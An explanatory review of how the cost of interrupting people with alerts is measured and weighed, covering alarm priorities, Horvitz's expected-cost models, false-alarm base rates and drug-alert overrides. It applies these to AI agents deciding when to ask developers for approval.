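Priorities are ordinal, so they rank alerts without measuring how much worse one is than another. Suppose a software team gives its agent's possible mistakes a severity of 1 for an hour of lost work, 2 for ten hours and 3 for a thousand. Three mistakes of severity 1 add up to the same score as one of severity 3, but the team loses three hours of work instead of a thousand.

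Multiplying ranks causes similar trouble. Suppose the team also scores likelihood, with 1 for a 1% chance and 3 for a 50% chance. An unlikely mistake of severity 3 and a likely mistake of severity 1 both score 3, but the expected loss is ten hours for the first and half an hour for the second.

These errors matter much more when a system has to decide whether to interrupt someone at all than when it only has to decide which of two alerts to show first, because it then has to compare the expected harm with the interruption cost. A label like "Priority 2" doesn't express harm in minutes or money, so it can't be compared with two minutes of a developer's time.

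People can also disagree about which class an alert belongs in. Ruskin and colleagues listed the failure of a localizer, the radio beam that lines up a landing aircraft with the runway, under priority 4, but the 2025 handbook lists it under priority 3. Either choice is reasonable, because the failure is an equipment fault that may also require a controller to intervene. The medical classes also overlap, since a problem that causes injury after "several minutes" fits the descriptions of both immediate and prompt. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin want at least three controllers to complete each step of the design process so that the team can measure how well they agree, though someone still has to settle any disagreements.

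Engineers who misjudge an alarm's priority tend to set it too high. In an engineering dissertation, Hills compared a company's alarm records with the industry standards and found five to six times the standard share of high-priority alarms. Fear of blame is one likely reason. Investigators can trace a low-priority ranking to the engineer who chose it if an accident follows, but when an accident happens because operators faced hundreds of high-priority alarms, each engineer who added one has a good excuse. The medical guidance counters this tendency by making the lowest acceptable priority the default.

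These rankings mostly leave out how much an alert disrupts the operator, which is the subject of the stage models of interruption. A cockpit caution has the same class whether the pilots are chatting or halfway through a checklist, unless the manufacturer has made its priority depend on the phase of flight. EEMUA's limit of one alarm every ten minutes protects the operator's time on average, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular alarm is worth sounding now. As a partial remedy, Stanton proposes showing the operator that a problem is waiting and forcing an interruption only when the problem needs immediate action.

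### Why rough classes remain useful

A pilot can tell red from amber at a glance, but has no time during a landing to compare an expected loss of 3.1 with one of 2.7. Those figures may also be little more than guesses, because engineers rarely have good statistics on how often a new aircraft will suffer a particular combination of faults. The engineers may still be able to agree that the crew would have only seconds to act if those faults occurred.

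Rough classes are also easy to check. A plant manager can count last month's high-priority alarms and find that they made up 35% of the total, without estimating the cost of any accident. The FAA advises manufacturers to document how they rank alerts within each class and why, so an inspector can question the reasoning behind an individual alert's rank.

Air traffic control has a procedure for checking decisions to silence alerts. A facility can create an area where the conflict alert stays off, for example because aircraft there often trigger it while flying safely. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set off the alert receive a full, formal review. If a review finds that the controller should have had an alert, the facility must turn it back on there.

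## How do researchers put a number on the cost of an interruption?

Alarm priorities have no unit, so a system needs another measure to weigh an alert against its interruption cost. In the late 1990s, researchers at Microsoft proposed estimating both on a single scale, which in their later work was dollars. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) derived the rule that a computer should announce a new email when the user would lose more by finding it later than by stopping to look at it now. Because both losses are uncertain, the computer compares their expected values.

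### The cost of alerting now

An alert costs more when it arrives in the middle of demanding work, but a computer can't observe concentration directly. The model therefore lists possible states of attention, such as focused writing, browsing documents or casual conversation. It estimates the probability of each state from clues like the user's calendar, typing and the sounds in the room. The expected cost of an alert (ECA) is:

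ECA = Σⱼ Cᵃ(A, Fⱼ) × p(Fⱼ | Eᵃ)

- A is the kind of alert, such as a chime or a pop-up window.
- Fⱼ is one of the possible states of attention, numbered by j.
- Cᵃ(A, Fⱼ) is what that alert costs a person in that state.
- Eᵃ is the evidence about the person's attention, and p(Fⱼ | Eᵃ) is the probability of the state given that evidence.
- Σⱼ means that the results for all the states are added together.

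Here is the calculation for a developer who may or may not be deep in a code review. All the figures are invented.

| State of attention | Probability | Cost of an alert | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating on the review | 0.6 | $4.00 | $2.40 |
| Doing light work | 0.3 | $2.00 | $0.60 |
| Taking a break | 0.1 | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| Expected cost | | | $3.05 |

### The cost of finding out later

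Horvitz and colleagues define the cost of delay by what the person could do with the information. Someone who reads about a competitive bid in the morning may still be able to make an offer, while someone who reads about it in the evening may not. The expected cost of delayed action (ECDA) is the difference between the best the person could expect to do in each case:

ECDA = maxₓ Σⱼ u(X, Hⱼ, t₀) × p(Hⱼ | E) − maxₓ Σⱼ u(X, Hⱼ, t) × p(Hⱼ | E)

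X is an action the person can take, and maxₓ picks the one with the best expected result. Hⱼ is a possible state of the world, E is the evidence about it, and u is the value of taking that action in that state at a given time. The message arrives at t₀ and the person acts on it at t.

Nobody could work out u for every email, so the model takes a shortcut. It sorts messages into classes, each of which loses value at a constant rate. The average rate is the message's expected criticality (EC), and multiplying it by the delay gives the expected cost of delayed review (ECDR):

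EC = Σᵢ Cᵈ(Hᵢ) × p(Hᵢ | Eᵈ)

ECDR = (t − t₀) × EC

Hᵢ now stands for a class of message, Cᵈ(Hᵢ) for the loss per minute in that class, and Eᵈ for the evidence in the message itself, such as its sender and wording. The person reads the message at t. In another invented example, a message has a 20% chance of being urgent, with a loss of 50 cents a minute, and an 80% chance of being routine, with a loss of one cent a minute. Its expected criticality is (0.2 × $0.50) + (0.8 × $0.01), or $0.108 a minute.

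Each of these classes has a rate of loss, unlike alarm priorities. Treating that rate as constant is a crude approximation because, as Horvitz and colleagues point out, a message about a meeting typically loses value more slowly once the meeting is over.

### Subtracting one from the other

People check their email without any prompting, so an alert is only worth the time it saves. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between unprompted checks the inspection interval. If the user last checked at time L, and Iⱼ is one possible length of the interval, with probability p(Iⱼ), then the expected loss without an alert is:

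ECDR′ = Σⱼ p(Iⱼ) × (L + Iⱼ − t₀) × EC

An alert at time t reduces the delay to t − t₀. The expected value of transmitting the alert (EVTA) is the loss it prevents, and the net value of the alert (NEVA) is what remains after subtracting the cost of the interruption:

EVTA = ECDR′ − (t − t₀) × EC

NEVA = EVTA − ECA

The computer should interrupt if NEVA is positive. If it decides the moment the message arrives, t equals t₀ and EVTA is simply the expected wait multiplied by the rate of loss. With the invented figures from above:

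| | Developer will look in 20 minutes | Developer will look in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of alerting now | $2.16 | $4.32 |
| Expected cost of the interruption | $3.05 | $3.05 |
| Net value | −$0.89 | +$1.27 |
| Decision | Wait | Interrupt |

Alerting and waiting cost the same when the wait is about 28 minutes. If the developer is equally likely to look in 20 minutes or 40, the average wait is 30 minutes, so sending an alert saves only 19 cents. A small error in any of the invented prices would reverse that decision.

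The model doesn't count the developer's own email checks as interruptions, although they also mean leaving the review. This is reasonable for people who check at natural breaks in their work, but less so for someone who checks every few minutes for fear of missing something, because one reliable alert might save that person several interruptions.

### Why bundling messages can help

Several messages that aren't worth an interruption individually may be worth one together. For n messages, the rule becomes:

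NEVA = Σᵢ EVTA(Mᵢ, t) − ECA(n)

Mᵢ is an individual message, and ECA(n) is the cost of a single alert about all n messages. A longer alert takes more effort to read, but the developer has to leave the review and find their place again only once. Suppose three messages are worth $1.50 each. Sending them separately would cost $3.05 each, a loss of $1.55 per message. A combined alert would cost $3.80 and be worth $4.50, for a net gain of 70 cents.

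Adding the values assumes the messages are independent. Horvitz and colleagues warn that the sum may be too high because messages that arrive in sequence often concern the same thing. If two of the three messages report the same failed test, the bundle is worth only about $3.00 and should wait.

### Where the prices come from

The 1999 formulas don't specify a unit of cost. In later work, Horvitz's group put a dollar price on an alert by asking people how much they would pay to avoid it. Decision analysts had already used this measure, willingness to pay, in medicine. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) reports that users were comfortable setting a dollar price for each combination of disruption and state of attention. In one of the paper's examples, a telephone call had the highest expected cost and a silent thumbnail alert the lowest. A thumbnail with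 a chime cost more than a full-sized alert without one.

Each kind of disruption needs a price in each state of attention, so the number of prices grows quickly. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes the Notification Platform, which handled messages across a person's devices and distinguished about 15 states of attention. With six kinds of disruption, that made about 90 prices, so users started from defaults and adjusted them with sliders. For each message, the platform calculated the net value of every combination of device and type of alert, allowing for the chance that the alert wouldn't reach the person, and chose the best.

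A calendar can supply some of the probabilities. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2002) describes a system of the same name that estimated how likely a user was to attend a scheduled meeting. The system then averaged the cost of interrupting the meeting with a default cost for that time of day, weighted by that likelihood. If an interruption would cost $5 in the meeting and $1 otherwise, and the user has an 80% chance of attending, the expected cost is $4.20.

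For the other side of the comparison, a program learned to estimate the urgency of email from about 1,500 messages that people had sorted by hand. It used features such as a sender in the user's own organization, a message addressed only to the user, or a phrase like "as soon as possible". One of the researchers then rated 200 of their own emails from 1 to 100, and Horvitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.9 between those ratings and the program's estimates. The estimates therefore closely matched one person's view of which messages were more urgent. The correlation doesn't test the size of the estimated losses, because it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large.

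### The Interruption Workbench

To estimate a person's state from their activity, a program needs examples in which that state is known. Horvitz and Apacible built a tool called the Interruption Workbench to collect them. A camera filmed office workers over the shoulder for five one-hour sessions while software logged their typing, mouse movements, applications and calendar. It also detected nearby conversation and whether the person was looking at the screen.

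Afterwards, the participants watched the recordings and marked when the cost of interrupting them changed between low, medium and high. They could set a dollar value for each level separately. The tool divided the sessions into two-second slices, learned from 85% of them which clues went with which level, and tested its predictions on the rest.

| Share of slices classified correctly | Participant 1 | Participant 2 |
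|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common level | 53% | 37% |
| Model using computer activity only | 64% | 60% |
| Model using all the clues | 73% | 64% |
| Model trained on the other participant | 32% | 28% |
| Model trained on three participants together | 55% | 66% |

The personal models clearly beat guessing, but the test was easier than real use would be. Horvitz and Apacible chose the test slices at random from the same sessions as the training slices. Participant 1's 9,384 slices included only 202 changes of level, about one every 93 seconds, so almost every test slice had near-identical neighbours in the training data. Accuracy on a new day would probably be lower.

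Accuracy is also an imperfect measure here because it counts only how often the model's best guess is right, while the cost formula uses the probabilities of all the levels. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong level distorts the cost estimate more than one that assigns it 51%.

Watching five hours of video is a lot to ask of an ordinary user. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) instead used a small pop-up that occasionally asked "busy or not busy?" during the working day. After several weeks, models for four users predicted their answers with 70% to 87% accuracy. The users found the pop-ups, which were themselves interruptions, "somewhat annoying". The system recorded an unanswered pop-up as "busy" if the person was using the computer or talking. That is a sensible guess, but someone might also ignore the question because they are tired of it.

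### Waiting for a better moment

The original rule compares interrupting now with leaving the user to find the message. A computer could also hold the message until the user is free or a deadline passes. Achloptas and Horvitz call this bounded deferral in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*.

Waiting another minute delays the message, but it avoids the cost of an interruption if the user becomes free in that minute. If an interruption costs $4 and the user becomes free at an average rate of once every two minutes, waiting saves about $2 a minute. The system should therefore hold a message whose delay costs $0.108 a minute until the user is free, however long that takes, but immediately deliver one whose delay costs $5 a minute. A deadline for interrupting makes sense only when the loss builds slowly at first and then faster, as it does for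 a message about a meeting that is about to begin.

In three days of data from 113 Microsoft employees, Achloptas and Horvitz found 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. A message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long spell than a short one, and the spread of the data implies an average wait of about 53 seconds. At $0.108 a minute, that delay costs about ten cents.

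The result seems to strongly favour waiting, but it depends on the rules the employees had written to define "busy", which were based on which application they were using and whether someone was talking in the office. A developer who switched from a code editor to a web browser to look something up might have counted as "free" under such a rule while still holding the whole problem in mind.

### Bother

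The prices in these models depend on what the person is doing now, not on how often the system has already interrupted. Fleming, Cheng and Cohen developed a separate line of models around what they call bother. In these models, the cost of a request depends on the user's willingness to help, their state of attention, the kind of request, and the requests that came before. A simplified version looks like this:

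bother = (base cost × unwillingness × attention) + bother left over from earlier requests

Suppose a short question has a base cost of 1, and the user is somewhat reluctant (1.5) and concentrating hard (2). Multiplying these gives a cost of 3 for the first question. If half the cost of each question remains after an hour, a user who answered two such questions an hour ago has 3 left over, which raises the cost of the next question to 6. The figures are invented, but they show how recent interruptions can make a question not worth asking when it otherwise would be.

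Cheng's model covers both asking a person a question and handing them the whole decision. Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about interaction for hospital decision making*, treats the handover as a question too: "Can you take over the decision making?" The person may agree, refuse or not answer, and the system has to plan for all three. Jung weighs the bother to the person against the benefit, which is the expected quality of the decision they would make.

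The choice is harder in emergency rooms because the experts are busy and the patients can't wait. Jung, in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, adds each expert's lack of expertise in the task and the task's criticality to the calculation, and updates the figures periodically as the situation changes. Cohen, Jung and colleagues (2011), in *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, report that the approach performed well in simulations of patient care. Simulated doctors are bothered in whatever way the programmer specifies, so these results can't show whether the formula for bother is right.

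### Measuring part of the cost with a stopwatch

An alert can distract users and also cover up their work. Horvitz and colleagues combined these two costs to keep their model simple. *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* (Hui, Gustafson and colleagues, 2008) instead splits the effect of an interface change into four parts: the effort of reading the options, the manual work saved, the work covered up (occlusion) and the clutter of unused functions (bloat).

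Researchers measured occlusion and bloat in separate experiments with 12 volunteers each. In the first, volunteers typed two letters, and a box of varying size, position and opacity popped up in between. Their speed depended mainly on whether the box covered the letter they needed and, if it did, how opaque it was. In the second, volunteers looked for items in menus of 18 to 152 entries, of which they used 15. For most volunteers, search time rose linearly with the number of unused entries.

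These are objective costs in seconds, which Hui and colleagues then adjusted for personal traits such as distractibility and tolerance of clutter. In a simulation with 162 types of user, their program added menu items for people who liked having many functions and removed them for some who didn't. Hui and colleagues acknowledge that interruption and disruption also matter in general, but the simulation used only bloat and savings, so their method accounts for the pop-up window but not for the user's lost train of thought.

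### Do people mean the prices they state?

A developer who says that avoiding a pop-up is worth $4 doesn't have to pay the $4. The answer also depends on income, since $4 means less to a well-paid engineer than to an intern who loses just as much concentration. People can only put a price on effects they notice, and the pilots in Latorella's study who forgot to tune the radio after a call may not have known they had skipped a step.

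Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, found signs that people's preferences differ depending on whether they imagine using a feature or actually try it. They studied a toolbar that suggested text styles in PowerPoint. Thirteen people stated their preferences after imagining how they would use it, and another eight after trying each option on real tasks. The two groups' preferences differed significantly overall (p < 0.01), and those who had tried the options tended to value the help more.

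Only one of the 18 situations differed significantly on its own, and Hui and Boutilier say their experiment can't establish which preferences are true. The toolbar offered help rather than delivering alerts, so the result can't be used to correct anyone's estimate of what an interruption costs. But it suggests asking people for these estimates after they have used a system for a while. This takes longer, since the hands-on sessions lasted two hours, compared with 30 minutes for the imagined ones.

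### Personal models and privacy

The price one person puts on an interruption doesn't transfer well to another person. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a study by Rosenthal and colleagues in which some mobile phone users didn't mind interruptions at work while others might find them significantly disruptive. The Workbench's predictions had the same problem, since a model trained on a different person did worse than always guessing the most common level.

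A model that estimates one person's interruption costs needs data about that person. BusyBody logged window titles, file names, web addresses, the user's location and when the user was speaking, and could send its logs to a server. An employer with access to these logs would have a detailed record of each person's day. The conversation detector may also pick up colleagues who never agreed to take part.

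Less sensing would reduce accuracy somewhat. As a rough guide, the Workbench's accuracy without the camera, microphone and calendar fell by nine percentage points for one participant and four for the other. Some users might reasonably prefer a less accurate model that senses less.

### Whose costs count?

Willingness to pay measures the cost to the person interrupted, but other people may bear the cost when the system stays silent. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe criticized earlier methods of handing decisions to people for ignoring the costs to the rest of the team.

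Suppose the coding agent's branch command has a 1% chance of destroying work worth $60 to the developer and $600 to colleagues. The developer's expected loss is 60 cents, which doesn't justify an interruption that costs $3.05. The expected loss to everyone is $6.60, which does justify it if the developer would catch the mistake. A system that learned only from the developer's preferences would not interrupt, leaving colleagues with an expected loss of $6.

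### What newer models have improved

Horvitz's formula evaluates each alert separately, so it doesn't account for the risk that users who get too many alerts over several weeks may turn them off. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, address this with a model that infers how engaged a user is from their behaviour over time. It chooses when to offer help partly by predicting whether the offer would make the user disengage or deactivate the AI. It can therefore withhold an offer that seems worthwhile now because of its effect on later ones.

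Language models have also made it practical to judge the content of a question. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge an AI agent one unit for each question it asks a user. They add up to one unit if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, for example because the user had already given the answer:

attention cost = Σ [1 + e(q) + w(q)]

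Here q is a question, e(q) is the effort of reading it, and w(q) is how avoidable it was. A language model scores both e(q) and w(q) from 0 to 1. The measure might be 1.35 units for a clear, necessary question and 2.4 for a confusing, needless one. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges who saw a difference in effort agreed with the measure 75% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much a unit of attention would have to be worth for two agents to be equally good, so they don't need to know its value in advance. Suppose one agent scores 50 points on its tasks and uses 6 units of attention, while another scores 45 and uses 2. The first gains five points for four extra units, so a user who values a unit of attention at more than 1.25 points should choose the second. Users only have to decide whether a unit is worth more or less than 1.25 points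 to them, which is easier than stating an exact value.

The measure leaves out how the cost of an interruption depends on what the person is doing, which is the part Horvitz's group worked hardest to estimate. The simulated users in these tests had no other work to interrupt, so the measure assigns a question the same cost whether it reaches a developer during a coffee break or in the middle of a difficult review.

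## What do false and needless alerts cost?

Under Horvitz's rule, a system weighs the value of an alert against the cost of interrupting the person. An unnecessary alert interrupts the person without providing any value. It can also do harm later if the person learns to ignore the system or respond more slowly.

### Five kinds of unwanted alert

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
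| False | The condition it signals is absent | A conflict alert sounds for two aircraft that are not in conflict |
| Nuisance | It is correct but needs no response | A doctor gets a warning about two drugs that the patient has long taken together without trouble |
| Badly timed | It comes too early or too late to be useful | A prompt asks a doctor to verify a new patient's home medications before the pharmacists have done their part |
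| Repeated | The person has already dealt with it | The same drug warning appears every time the doctor renews the prescription |
| Misleading | It points to the wrong problem | A prompt about suicide risk appears because depression is on the patient's general list of problems, though the patient is in hospital for something else |

The prompts about home medications and suicide risk come from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, which lists faulty alerts in a hospital's computer system.

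False alerts and needless alerts need different fixes. A more accurate detector raises fewer false alarms, but it will still warn doctors about drugs their patients tolerate well, because those warnings are correct. To suppress them, the system needs more information about the patient.

Unwanted alerts can outnumber useful ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African air traffic system that produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were unnecessary. They based these estimates on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so the figures can include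 correct alerts that needed no response.

### Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will usually be wrong when it sounds if the danger is rare enough. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a real danger. The detector catches 99% of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 2% of the safe cases. In 100,000 checks, this gives:

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
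| Dangerous | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Safe | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Only 99 (about 4.7%) of the 2,097 alerts are real. This share is the alert's positive predictive value. The negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, is above 99.99%.

If one check in ten involved a real danger, about 85% of the same detector's alerts would be real. When dangers are rare, catching the last 1% of them would barely change the share of alerts that are real. To make half the alerts real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

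The calculation also applies to the automatic reviewer in Claude Code. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the agent's actions is dangerous. With the error rates that Anthropic measured, only about 1% of the actions flagged by the fast first filter would be dangerous, rising to about 17% of those still flagged after the slower second check.

### Where to set the threshold

A typical detector measures how strongly the evidence points to danger and sounds an alert above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangers but raises more false alarms. According to signal detection theory, the system should alert when:

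P(evidence | danger) / P(evidence | safe) ≥ ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_M)

- The left side compares how likely the evidence would be in a dangerous case and in a safe one.
- p is the base rate.
- C_FA is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with a correct silence.
- C_M is the extra cost of a miss compared with a hit.

The alert threshold should therefore be higher when the danger is rare and lower when a miss would do serious harm. Colcombe points out that these two factors often favor opposite thresholds in aviation, where conflicts are rare but potentially disastrous. Designers usually give more weight to the potential disaster and accept many false alarms.

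In the branch-deletion example, a request takes two minutes and a bad command destroys ten hours of work. A false alarm takes two minutes more than a correct silence, and a miss loses 598 minutes more than a hit. If one command in 1,000 is bad, the threshold is 999 × 2/598, or about 3.3. The agent should ask when the evidence is at least 3.3 times as likely with a bad command as with a harmless one, which means asking whenever the evidence raises the probability of harm to at least 1 in 300.

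At that threshold, borderline requests would be worth making even though 299 of every 300 would be false alarms. A high share of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself prove that the threshold is wrong.

The rule assumes that the person responds to the thousandth alert as well as to the first. Sorkin and Woods (1985), cited in Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only if the false-alarm rate is fairly low. The threshold that works best for the detector alone may therefore be too low for the detector and the person together.

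Designers can also make alerts more accurate by delaying them. Colcombe notes that a collision alert could be almost perfectly accurate if it sounded just before impact, but the pilot would have no time to turn.

### Should a person or a machine detect the failure?

Some failures don't need both a detector and a person. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose giving the job to whichever has the higher expected value. Their criterion uses the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If correct decisions count as zero, it reduces to choosing the lower expected loss:

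expected loss per check = p × P(miss) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

In this invented comparison, a miss costs 600 minutes and a false alarm costs 10.

| | Person | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 20% | 2% |
| False alarms | 1% | 5% |
| Expected loss if 1 check in 1,000 is a failure | 0.22 minutes | 0.51 minutes |
| Expected loss if 1 check in 100 is a failure | 1.30 minutes | 0.62 minutes |

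Automation is the better choice when failures are more common than about 1 in 270. When failures are rarer than that, the person is better, because the automation's false alarms do more harm than the person's misses. Each one's error rates stay the same as failures become more common, so a team can't choose between them from error rates alone.

The person's error rates are hard to estimate, because someone who waits hours for a rare failure may miss more failures than they would in a short test. The simplified formula also leaves out the time they spend watching.

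### Compliance and reliance

An alarm affects people when it is silent as well as when it sounds. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, use Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting as the alarm suggests when it sounds, and reliance, which means taking no action while it stays silent.

In Meyer's account, false alarms reduce compliance, meaning that people respond to alarms slowly or not at all because earlier ones were false (the "cry wolf" effect). Misses reduce reliance, so people keep checking the raw data themselves and have less time for other work. But high reliance is also dangerous, because people who have never known a system to miss anything are very unlikely to notice its first miss, as Colcombe notes.

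Lowering the threshold therefore helps a person's other work by making it safer to look away while the system is silent, but hurts it by interrupting them more often. Wickens and Colcombe tested this with student pilots, who kept a cursor on target while watching a display of nearby aircraft. When the alarm made four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each, the pilots complied less but did better at both detecting conflicts and tracking. But in a dissertation reporting four experiments with the same kind of display, Colcombe concluded that higher false-alarm rates made tracking and memory worse.

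The disagreement makes it hard to recommend a threshold from these experiments. They are also of little use for judging very rare dangers, since even the alarm that Wickens and Colcombe made prone to false alarms was right 72% of the time in its on-off version.

False alarms may reduce reliance too. In *Fault management in supervisory control*, 39 maritime students diagnosed faults in a simulated ship. False alarms changed how often the students checked the ship's subsystems and made them slower to solve problems. Manzey and colleagues did not find that false alarms reduced reliance in their own experiments, but they cite other studies that did.

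### What people do when most alarms are false

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers as faulty while participants also ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic. The alarm always caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real.

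| Experiment | People | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Most common response when 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | Checking impossible | 1 | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | 1 | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | 1 | Check |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | 2 | Ignore |

When checking was impossible, 16 of the 35 people whose alarms were real half the time or less ignored more than 90% of them. This was sensible, because people lost the same number of points for missing a real alarm as for responding to a false one. If only 10% of alarms are real, ignoring them all gives the right answer 90% of the time. Another 16 people responded to only some alarms. They had no way to tell which were real, so when fewer than half were, responding to any lowered their expected score.

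The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared when people could check the alarms. In the second experiment, people made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were real, but on 82% when 70% were real. They did better with the less reliable alarms because they checked almost all of them, whereas they often acted on the more reliable ones without checking. They seem to have feared misses more than false alarms, even though the penalties were equal.

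All this checking took time from the other task, so the false alarms now led to lost work instead of missed faults. In the three groups with the least trustworthy alarms, people completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

Nearly doubling the time needed for a check reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task had a larger effect. People whose alarms were real only 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them. The added task also made people more likely to trust silence without checking. In the second experiment, participants checked almost none of the silences when 98% were correct. When 93% were correct, they checked about 40% without the added task but only about 9% with it.

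This suggests that a quick way to verify alerts is valuable to supervisors of AI agents, but that they may not use it on a busy day. The participants were students who each made a few hundred decisions and lost only points for mistakes, so the percentages may not hold for professionals who have worked with the same alarm for months.

When people can't check whether an alarm is real, and missing a real one would do serious harm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring a response to every alarm, as airline pilots are required to respond to collision-avoidance alerts. If more than half the alarms are real, they suggest automating the response, since people will respond to nearly all of them anyway.

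### The controllers who did not ignore real alerts

Air traffic controllers have dealt with false alarms for years. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 495 conflict alerts and found that 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58%.

Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. A conference paper on the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that centres with higher false-alert rates did not have more cases of aircraft getting too close to each other.

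The result fits the chemical plant experiments, since controllers can check an alert against the radar display. They are also already watching the traffic, so they often know what the alert is about. A developer who has spent the last hour on other work hasn't been following the agent's task in this way when its request arrives.

The study covered only five facilities, and more than half the alerts were real. It is good evidence that false alarms don't always produce a cry-wolf effect, but it can't show what controllers would do if 95% of alerts were false.

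### Why doctors override drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drugs that may be harmful together, but doctors usually override the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimated an average of 90% from 16 articles.

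These high override rates don't show whether doctors override the right alerts. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 alerts call for a change of prescription. A doctor who overrides only the 900 needless alerts has the same 90% override rate as one who overrides 900 at random, including about 90 of the important ones.

Two studies of intensive care units show that the override rate is a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, reports that doctors overrode 92% of drug-interaction alerts in a study by Wong and colleagues and about 87% in one by Rehr and colleagues. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in Wong's study and none in Rehr's. Some of that gap may be due to different criteria, since each study set its own.

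A doctor can also override an alert and still follow its advice. Doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). In 33% of the overrides they gave the reason "will monitor as recommended", and in 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did what they said, about six in ten overrides followed the alert's advice. But some doctors may have picked the quickest reason on the menu, so someone would have to check the patients' records to find out.

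Overrides can still be unsafe. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can make doctors override alerts out of habit and miss the real ones. People who approve AI agents' requests may develop a similar habit.

A lower override rate wouldn't necessarily help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimated odds of harm fell by 14%, with a margin of error from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase. The alerts might prevent some harm, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

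### Alerts that state how likely the danger is

A likelihood alert has more than one level, such as red for "probably dangerous" and amber for "possibly dangerous". Suppose the detector with 2,097 alerts marked 300 red, 80 of them real, and the other 1,797 amber, 19 of them real. About 27% of red alerts would then be real, compared with about 1% of amber ones. The detector is no more accurate, but the person now knows which alerts to trust more.

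Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* compared likelihood alarms with on-off alarms. People using likelihood alarms trusted the system more, complied with its alarms more, and did better at both the alarm task and their other work. Being able to check alerts improved people's decisions with both systems but hurt their other work only with the on-off alarm. The number of alarm levels may matter too. In an experiment reported in Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, people made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels, more with three, and the most with an on-off alarm.

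Wickens and Colcombe, however, found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to their cockpit alarm. In their first experiment, the middle level sped up pilots' responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them down when it was hard. This is worrying because the alarm is meant to help busy people. But Sorkin and colleagues (1988) had found that likelihood alarms helped most when the other task was difficult.

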